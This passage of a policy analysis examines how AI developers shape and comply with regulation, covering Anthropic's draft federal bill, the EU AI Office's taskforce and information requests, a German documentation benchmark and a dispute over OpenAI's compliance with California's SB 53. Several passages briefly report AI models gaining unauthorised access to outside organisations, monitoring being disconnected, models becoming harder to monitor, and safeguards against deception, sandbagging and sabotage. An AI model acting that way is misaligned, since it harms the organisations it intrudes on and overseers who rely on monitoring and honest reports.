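Besides answering questions, a developer can draft the rule. On 16 October 2026, after Politico reported on the bill, Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating draft federal legislation among US lawmakers (The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*).

The draft sets thresholds for harm. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes the procedure:

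1. Independent evaluators who have registered with the Commerce Department assess the developer and its models. The developer may pay them, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.
2. An evaluator that finds an imminent risk of this kind reports it to the department within 72 hours.
3. The department may ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. It cannot do so itself, and no other part of the government may suspend a model's development or use.

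The thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion already appear in California's SB 53, where they help define the risks that a developer must assess and report. In Anthropic's draft, the same thresholds limit when the government may stop a model. A threshold that works well for deciding what to report may be much too high for deciding when to intervene, especially if officials must also show that the danger is imminent. A regulator who borrows a threshold from another law should check what crossing it would trigger in the new law.

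Harm is also much harder to calculate than compute. Officials can check a figure such as 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP against a cloud firm's records, but no formula gives the chance that a model will help someone kill 50 people. Any estimate depends on the evaluator's judgement, so the rules for choosing and paying evaluators matter as much as the threshold.

Anthropic has a visible interest in the procedure because the Commerce Department shut down its frontier models in June with an export control order. Under the draft, the department would have to convince a judge before shutting down a model. Many developers would reasonably want this protection against arbitrary shutdowns. But people who want the government to act quickly could reasonably prefer to let it suspend a model for a few days and have a judge review the decision afterwards.

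Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had done. He also considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill that would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

The sharpest dispute concerned state laws. Anthropic's draft bill would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. In June Anthropic had written that states should keep full authority unless Congress passed a strong federal law. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the draft was too weak to meet that condition. He also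 thought it was a very bad sign that Anthropic had offered the draft as a template, because this suggested the company would be content with a compromise he found unacceptable.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, responded within days. He said the company had shared the draft with a few congressional offices that wanted to see its ideas as a bill. He agreed that parts of the draft could be better and promised to revise the section on state laws to make clearer that states keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating whether a developer can shut a model down. His statement did not include the revised text, and Mowshowitz still found the position unacceptable.

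Anthropic promised this change after the public saw the draft. The congressional offices may have had similar objections, but nobody outside them could know. A developer's draft is still useful to lawmakers because it shows exactly what the company would accept. Lawmakers should publish it with the company's name and ask the company's competitors and critics to comment before adopting any of its wording.

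### Safeguards for officials

Officials should begin by sending the same written questions to every developer near the threshold, asking for numbers, units and the method of calculation. The EU already requires developers who notify the Commission about a model to give their compute estimate to two significant figures and describe how they arrived at it.

A shared test case would show where the rule is unclear. Officials could describe a model with 110 billion parameters, including its reinforcement learning and synthetic data, and ask every respondent to calculate its total compute under the draft rule. If some answer 7.9 × 10²⁴ operations and others 1.09 × 10²⁵, the draft needs a better definition. The exercise reveals no trade secrets, so small developers, cloud firms and researchers could also take part. Respondents would have to show their arithmetic, which would make strategic answers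 harder to hide.

Developers' real compute figures need more protection. Developers could report planned and past compute in confidence, and officials could publish how many models fall into broad bands, such as 3 × 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ and 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁵. With so few companies, a narrow band could identify one, so officials might merge any band that contains fewer than three developers. The public could then see roughly how many models each proposed threshold would cover.

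Written opinions need less secrecy than figures. The Commission and the EU's data protection board published more than 100 responses to a consultation on another set of guidelines, according to The Brussels Times (*EU evaluates public feedback on merging digital markets, GDPR enforcement*). For two earlier consultations on the AI Act, the Commission published an analysis of the answers to all 88 questions, according to Malta's data protection authority (IDPC, 2025). The Centre for European Policy Studies wrote that analysis. Campaigners had worried about the centre's corporate members during the drafting of the EU code. Publishing the responses alongside a summary lets readers check whether the summary is fair.

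Officials also need their own technical staff, with no financial interest in a developer. One or two engineers could repeat the calculations in this section within a day if they had the records. Judging claims that something is impossible or too expensive is harder and requires experience of training large models. People with that experience often come from the developers and may hope to return. A regulator can require them to sell their shares and keep them away from decisions about a former employer for a year or two. It can also borrow specialists from universities, as the Commission does with its pool of experts, provided it checks who funds their research.

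A public log should record every meeting with a developer, including separate workshops for providers like those the EU held for its code. Each entry should give the date, the participants, the subject and any papers the developer handed over. Germany's register shows that such a log can be practical. It lists nine papers on the AI Act that Microsoft sent to German officials between December 2024 and March 2026, with the recipients and links to the documents. Confidential figures can stay out of the log, but it should note that a developer supplied them. As with the EU code, other ministries should add the papers they receive.

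Finally, officials should publish a reason for each change they accept. The Commission's footnote on the 10²³ threshold is a good short example, because readers can see which evidence changed and can disagree with the choice. But in its section on modified models, the Commission doesn't mention that the combined rule was removed. It could explain who asked for that change, which small firms it protects, how many models could now pass 10²⁵ without an assessment, and when it will check whether any have.

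## After adoption: continued talks and signs of compliance

The margin of error in the Commission's guidelines leaves open what happens when a developer's compute estimate falls just below the threshold. Every rule leaves questions like this to the officials who apply it, and they often settle them in talks with the firms concerned. Consultation therefore continues after adoption, usually with fewer people. By late 2026 there was some evidence of what developers had done under the new rules, but little of it shows whether consultation made a difference.

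### The signatories' taskforce

Companies that signed the EU's code of practice have set up a Signatory Taskforce to help them apply it consistently. The AI Office chairs the taskforce, and its rules and member list are public, according to the European Commission. Because the taskforce is a group of signatories, it has no seats for Meta or for the authors, researchers and business users whom the code affects.

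The taskforce held its fourth meeting on 17 July 2026, about two weeks before the Commission gained the power to fine providers. It discussed three subjects:

- Monitoring after release. The AI Office explained how data on the way people use a model could feed into the provider's assessment of systemic risk. A provider might learn, for example, that customers had connected the model to tools its own testers never tried.
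- Marginal-risk clauses. These let a developer release a riskier model if competitors already offer comparably unsafe ones. The office said a company could rely on such a clause only in exceptional circumstances and under strict conditions on evidence and procedure.
- Web crawlers. Signatories must publish information about the crawlers they use and how these respond to robots.txt. Rights holders should also receive automatic notice when that information changes.

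Accounts differ on how much the meeting settled. Digital Magazin, a German outlet, presents the results as firm obligations, while CADE Project's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports only that the office discussed how usage data could support monitoring. The second account is probably more accurate, since the measures on monitoring and crawlers were already in the code. The office was firmest about marginal risk, but Digital Magazin reports that the office had no finished method for deciding whether a rival's model was less safe.

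Companies can use these meetings to find out what the office expects, such as what an engineer should record after a model's release, before a mistake leads to a fine. Officials also learn which measures are hard to carry out.

The discussion of marginal risk shows the danger of deciding in private what a rule means. A generous reading of the exception would let one careless developer lower the standard for all the others. The office discussed the exception with the companies that might use it, but not with the people who would bear the risk. The office chose a strict reading. If it had chosen a lenient one, outsiders would have learned of it only afterwards.

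The office published its report 17 days after the meeting, so outsiders at least know what the taskforce discussed. The office could go further by publishing each interpretation it plans to adopt and taking written comments for two or three weeks. That would also help providers that did not sign the code, because the AI Act applies to them too.

### Informal dialogues and the Advisory Forum

The AI Office also talks to providers individually. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler calls the office's approach before August 2026 "very cooperative". He is a lawyer whose firm represents providers, so he saw these contacts from the companies' side. The Act lets the office open a structured dialogue with a provider before formally requesting information, as the European Commission's *Article 91* explains.

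Such talks work well for questions about one company's unreleased model or confidential data, but poorly for settling questions that affect everybody. Officials can tell the two apart by asking whether the answer would be the same for every provider. For example, the office can reply privately to a company that asks whether its own draft summary of training data is detailed enough, but it should publish the answer if the company asks how much detail any summary needs.

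Informal talks also depend on what a company is willing to offer. In May 2026, OpenAI offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model. The Commission had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic about its Mythos model but had not obtained access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Both companies had signed the code. Anthropic was restricting Mythos to selected partners at the time, so its caution may have reflected security concerns more than its view of the EU's rules.

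The Advisory Forum, a standing body of commercial and non-commercial members that advises on the AI Act, gives other interests a more regular role. Uuk (2026), writing for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the forum held its second meeting on 16 November 2026. Members adopted rules of procedure and elected two co-chairs, one from the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe and one from a Portuguese analytics company. They also discussed whether to work on AI companions or AI agents.

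The forum was therefore still organising itself three and a half months after the Commission's power to fine took effect, whereas the signatories had met four times by July. The forum also covers much more than the code. The AI Office could reduce this imbalance by sending the forum each interpretation the taskforce is discussing and giving it time to reply before companies rely on that interpretation.

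### Changing the threshold

Jurisdictions differ in who can revise a compute threshold and when it is best to comment. In the EU, the Commission can change the 10²⁵ figure without reopening the AI Act. It does this through a delegated act, a form of secondary law that takes effect unless Parliament or the member states object. The Commission has no yearly deadline for a decision, so people who want a different figure have to keep watching for a draft.

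The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk on grounds other than compute. In its guidance on AI agents, it says a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive. This lets officials cover a dangerous model that falls below the compute threshold, but developers lose some certainty because computing logs don't measure autonomy. Officials should therefore consult on how they will measure autonomy as well as on the compute threshold.

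In California, by contrast, SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to review the definitions by a fixed date each year. The department must prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training begins and that outsiders can verify. People who comment can use these criteria to argue for or against a proposal. However, the department only recommends changes, and legislators would have to pass a new law to make them.

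A regular review date helps small open-source groups plan their responses. It also lets companies ask for a higher threshold every year, which they can afford to do. The department could limit this by requiring anyone who repeats a request to say what evidence has changed since the last review.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, left the compute threshold to a government decree. The science ministry took public comments on the draft decree until 22 December 2025 and set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Companies had to comply one month after comments closed. The government can amend the decree without a new legislative vote, so it can correct a mistake faster than California can.

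The ministry also deferred fines for at least a year. Companies can use that time to ask questions and change their procedures, and officials can revise unclear guidance before anyone is fined for misunderstanding it. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, which would mean little to a company training a model at that scale. The deferral therefore helps the small firms that fall under the Act's other duties more.

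The deferral lets researchers compare compliance before and after fines become possible. Fear of a fine cannot explain compliance during the grace period. If developers start to meet their duties only when fines become possible, consultation and guidance probably had less effect than the penalty.

### A year without fines in the EU

The EU's duty to publish training-data summaries took effect a year before the European Commission could fine anyone for breaching it. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models already on the market when the duty began in August 2025, according to the Commission, so a missing summary is not always a breach.

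Few summaries appeared at first. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, assessed five in the first months of 2026 and judged all adequate except the one for Microsoft's Phi model. They found none from OpenAI, Google or xAI, though Hugging Face and Swiss AI, both much smaller, had produced good ones.

Microsoft, OpenAI and Google had signed the code in full, while neither Hugging Face nor Swiss AI appears on the Commission's list of signatories. Five summaries are far too few for a general conclusion, and smaller organisations that publish their work openly have less to hide. But the result makes it hard to treat a signature as a sign that a company will meet its legal duties promptly, and it weakens the excuse that the task was too difficult.

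Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* suggests that providers were using the year without enforcement to delay while they waited for someone else to publish first, and that they may also have been reluctant to admit how similar their data sources were. Both explanations are plausible, but no direct evidence supports either. If the first is right, South Korea risks the same delay unless its ministry checks on progress during the grace period.

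### The first requests for information

The AI Office first used its enforcement powers in late August 2026, when it requested information from AI developers. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that this was the first use. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but Mätzler gives 24 August. The earlier date seems more likely because 29 August was a Saturday.

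The office sent one set of requests to more than 30 companies that had neither published training summaries nor joined the informal dialogues. It asked them for the summaries and for an account of how they complied with copyright law. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. The Commission had not named the companies, and the requests did not mean that it had found a breach.

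The office picked this group because its members had neither published a summary nor joined the dialogues, so the group is not evidence that companies outside the dialogues comply less. A company that had joined the dialogues but published nothing would not be in it. To compare participants with non-participants, an outsider would need to know how many companies took part in the dialogues, how many of those had published a summary, and how many had published one without taking part. None of these numbers is public.

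The office's choice also gives providers a reason to talk. If a provider can delay a formal request by attending a few meetings, some will attend without intending to change anything. Officials can prevent this by agreeing on a date for the summary at the first meeting and sending the request if the provider misses it.

The other set of requests concerned safety and security. They reportedly went to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to a monthly round-up on Mondaq (2026). All three companies had signed the code but still faced formal questions. The requests followed incidents that summer in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

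Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the office found the documents insufficient. In November, the Commission asked both companies for more. Uuk's newsletter reports that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

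Legal experts disagreed about whether the AI Act covered these incidents. An earlier consultation might have revealed this uncertainty if it had asked people to apply the draft rules to an accident during internal testing. Officials could still run this exercise, since it needs only an invented case and would help every developer.

Companies have strong reasons to answer. According to Mondaq, the Commission can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover for ignoring a request or giving misleading information. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate the model, require corrections and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. Prompt replies will therefore show that companies take the penalties seriously, but may not tell us anything about ownership.

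### What a benchmark found about documentation

In mid-2026, researchers at Bundesdruckerei, Germany's state-owned security printer, compared the public documentation of signatories' models with that of other models. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) examined 39 models from 13 providers as part of a wider benchmark for German public administration. The researchers turned the code's requirements into 20 questions on subjects such as licences, training data and energy use, and also asked whether the provider had signed the code.

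Two members of the team scored each answer from public sources. A model received two points for clear information, one for partial information and none for no information, for a maximum of 42. An AI system repeated the scoring, and the team reviewed the 27 percent of answers where its score differed from theirs.

Signatories' models averaged 27.6 points and the others 26.3. Dalerci and colleagues call the difference marginal, but signatories earn two of their points just for signing the code. Without those points, they would average 25.6, which is 0.7 below the others. The table converts the published percentages into points.

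| Subject | Maximum points | Signatories | Others | Signatories' lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use and deployment | 6 | 63.0% | 46.8% | +1.0 |
| Distribution and access | 6 | 76.8% | 84.9% | −0.5 |
| Architecture and properties | 6 | 93.5% | 100% | −0.4 |
| Training and data | 8 | 45.1% | 51.2% | −0.5 |
| Computing resources and energy | 6 | 5.6% | 16.7% | −0.7 |
| Signature of the code | 2 | 100% | 0% | +2.0 |

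A seventh subject, model identification, accounts for the small remainder. Dalerci and colleagues attribute the signatories' lead almost entirely to use and deployment, but the signature itself contributes twice as many points.

The researchers' explanation for the differences between subjects is more convincing. The signatories in the sample mostly sell access to their models, so they need to tell customers what uses are acceptable. The other group has more open-weight models, and publishing a model's weights reveals much of its design. These differences come from how the companies do business and would exist without a code.

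The benchmark is also only a loose measure of compliance. Its questions cover information that the AI Office can request, but a provider may satisfy the office without publishing all of it. Many of the models, such as GPT-4o and Gemma 2, came out before the code existed, so signing could not have influenced their original documentation. The 18 models from signatories came from just four companies. Meta refused to sign, yet two of its Llama models scored 31, the same as the best models from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

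The benchmark is therefore weak evidence that signing made no difference, but stronger evidence that an official cannot judge how well a model is documented by checking whether its developer signed. Swiss AI's Apertus 70B was the most fully documented model, with 38 points, and its developers had designed it with the AI Act in mind.

### An alleged breach in California

California's SB 53 makes large developers write, publish and follow their own safety frameworks. On 5 February 2026, five weeks after the law took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model that the company treated as having "high" capability in cybersecurity, and the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) describes the company's precautions.

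The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore the law, a claim OpenAI disputes (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The group said a high cybersecurity rating should have triggered safeguards against a model deceiving its users, hiding its abilities or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

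OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance". It said the framework required these safeguards only when a model combined high cyber capability with the ability to work on its own for long periods, and that tests and internal experts had not found this ability in GPT-5.3-Codex. The company admitted that the wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified its meaning in the model's safety report. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes.

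Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that had backed SB 1047, did not find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have resolved any doubt before the release, and pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The California attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and the allegation remained unproven.

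The case fits poorly with the idea that firms follow rules they helped to write. OpenAI wrote this rule itself, yet within weeks of the law taking effect it was arguing about what the text meant. Writing the framework may still have made OpenAI more willing to follow it in general. But it also let the company explain its own words after the fact, and outsiders had no agreed text to compare with that explanation.

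California could reduce such disputes by asking developers to describe in their frameworks, for each set of safeguards, an example of a model that triggers them and one that does not. An example of a model with high cyber capability and little autonomy would have settled this argument before the release.

The number of allegations against a company is a poor measure of compliance, because detailed promises are easier to check than vague ones. A developer with a looser framework might have released the same model without attracting a complaint. Companies also attract more scrutiny after an accident. In August 2026, state attorneys general wrote in their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) that the company "may have violated State and federal law", including consumer-protection law. They cited press reports that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. The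 letter is also an allegation, and it concerns a far more serious event than a dispute over the wording of a framework.

### How selection misleads

Even with perfect compliance data, comparing signatories of a voluntary code with other firms could give the wrong answer about whether signing improves compliance. Suppose a rule applies to twenty developers. Ten are careful and meet 90 percent of its requirements, while ten are careless and meet 30 percent. Eight careful firms and two careless ones sign the code, and none changes its behaviour afterwards. Signatories would meet 78 percent of the requirements on average and the other firms 42 percent, even though signing had no effect.

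The signatories then comply at (8 × 90 + 2 × 30) / 10 = 78 percent, and the rest at (2 × 90 + 8 × 30) / 10 = 42 percent. This 36-point gap comes entirely from which firms chose to sign, but an official who compared the two averages would credit it to the code. Careful firms have good reason to sign, because they already do most of what the code requires.

The table changes one or two assumptions at a time.

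| Situation | Signatories | Others | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing has no effect | 78% | 42% | 36 points |
| Signing adds 5 points | 83% | 42% | 41 points |
| Signing has no effect, but careful firms improve by 5 points anyway | 82% | 43% | 39 points |
| Two careful and eight careless firms sign, and signing adds 10 points | 52% | 78% | −26 points |

In the last row, the code works quite well but appears to do harm. That could happen if firms signed the code to improve a bad reputation. A small or negative gap, such as the one in the German benchmark, therefore doesn't prove that a code is useless.

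Measuring all the firms before and after some of them sign solves part of the problem. If signing adds 5 points, signatories rise from 78 to 83 percent while the others stay at 42, and the difference between the two groups' gains is 5 points, which is correct. But in the third row, signatories gain 4 points and the others gain 1, so the method wrongly attributes the 3-point difference to the code. An official can check for this error by measuring compliance several times before anyone signs, to see whether the future signatories were already improving faster.

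Companies that choose to join a consultation, whether by answering a request for comments or attending a dialogue, may have been more careful to begin with. The researchers in Vietnam therefore chose at random which firms to consult.

### Data and comparisons that would do better

A fairer version of the German benchmark would follow the same companies over time. Researchers could score models that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral AI released in the year before July 2025 and in the year after, and do the same for Meta and other developers that did not sign. They could also leave out the question about the signature and compare open-weight models only with one another.

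xAI offers another comparison because it signed only the chapter on safety and security. If signing matters, its record on safety should improve more than its record on transparency and copyright, relative to companies that signed everything. One company cannot settle the question, and xAI presumably signed the chapter it already found easiest. Still, this comparison removes differences between companies in size, country and attitude to regulation.

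Publication dates can help show whether developers comply out of goodwill or fear of penalties. Researchers could count the training summaries available on 1 August 2026, just before the Commission can fine anyone, then on 23 August, before the likely date of the first requests, and again three months later. If the number rose only after the requests, that would suggest the requests worked better than the dialogues. Researchers would have to exclude models released before August 2025, whose deadline has not yet passed.

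The AI Office could also test whether dialogue leads companies to publish more summaries. It could randomly choose half of the more than 30 companies on its list to invite first, then compare how many in each half published one. With only 15 companies in each half, a difference between 50 and 80 percent would fall just short of the usual standard for ruling out chance, so the office would have to combine several rounds or also measure the quality of the summaries. The experiment need not delay enforcement, because the office could still send every company a formal request with the same deadline.

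The office already receives much of the necessary data. According to the European Commission, providers use a secure platform to send it notifications of models with systemic risk, serious incident reports, safety frameworks and reports on individual models. The office could publish how many documents arrived on time and how many it had to send back, with separate totals for signatories and non-signatories. Where a group contains only two or three companies, it could show independent researchers the figures in confidence. The performance indicators that the chairs removed from the code would have provided some of this information automatically.

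These totals would still depend on what companies report about themselves. Several nonprofits, members of the European Parliament and researchers made this point in a November open letter to EU leaders, according to Uuk's newsletter. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about compute and test results. Without some checks, people studying the totals could mistake better reporting for safer conduct.

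### Signs of ownership

A company that accepts a rule and wants it to work will probably sometimes do more than the law can force it to. Officials can look for this as a sign of acceptance, although a company may have other reasons for any given act.

| Possible sign | What an outsider can check | What else might explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The company acts early | Whether it publishes a summary for an older model well before August 2027 | A large customer asked for it |
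| It resolves doubts before a release | Dated versions of its safety framework, with reasons for each change | It loosened the framework to fit the new model |
| It keeps a safeguard that a rival has dropped | Whether it relies on a marginal-risk clause | Its customers would object to a weaker model |
| It reports bad news fully | Whether the regulator has to ask again for basic facts | Journalists already had the story |
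| It gives evaluators real access | What they asked to see, what they received and when | It wanted favourable publicity |
| It supports the rule when politics change | Its lobbying papers on proposals to weaken the rule | The rule burdens its competitors more |

A sign of compliance is stronger evidence when the company gives something up and no penalty is near. OpenAI offered access in May, before the Commission could fine the company, so the offer is more informative than a prompt reply to a formal request in September. But an offer is only a first step, and officials should record what they were able to test. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic provided after the summer's incidents are harder to interpret, because the companies sent them without a formal request but the AI Office still had to ask for more.

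Officials should also ask who in the company is responsible for each duty, whether that person can delay a release, and whether they have ever done so. If an engineer can explain how the company counts its compute and describe a recent decision that the rule changed, that is better evidence that the company treats the rule as its own than a signature or a friendly comment in a consultation.
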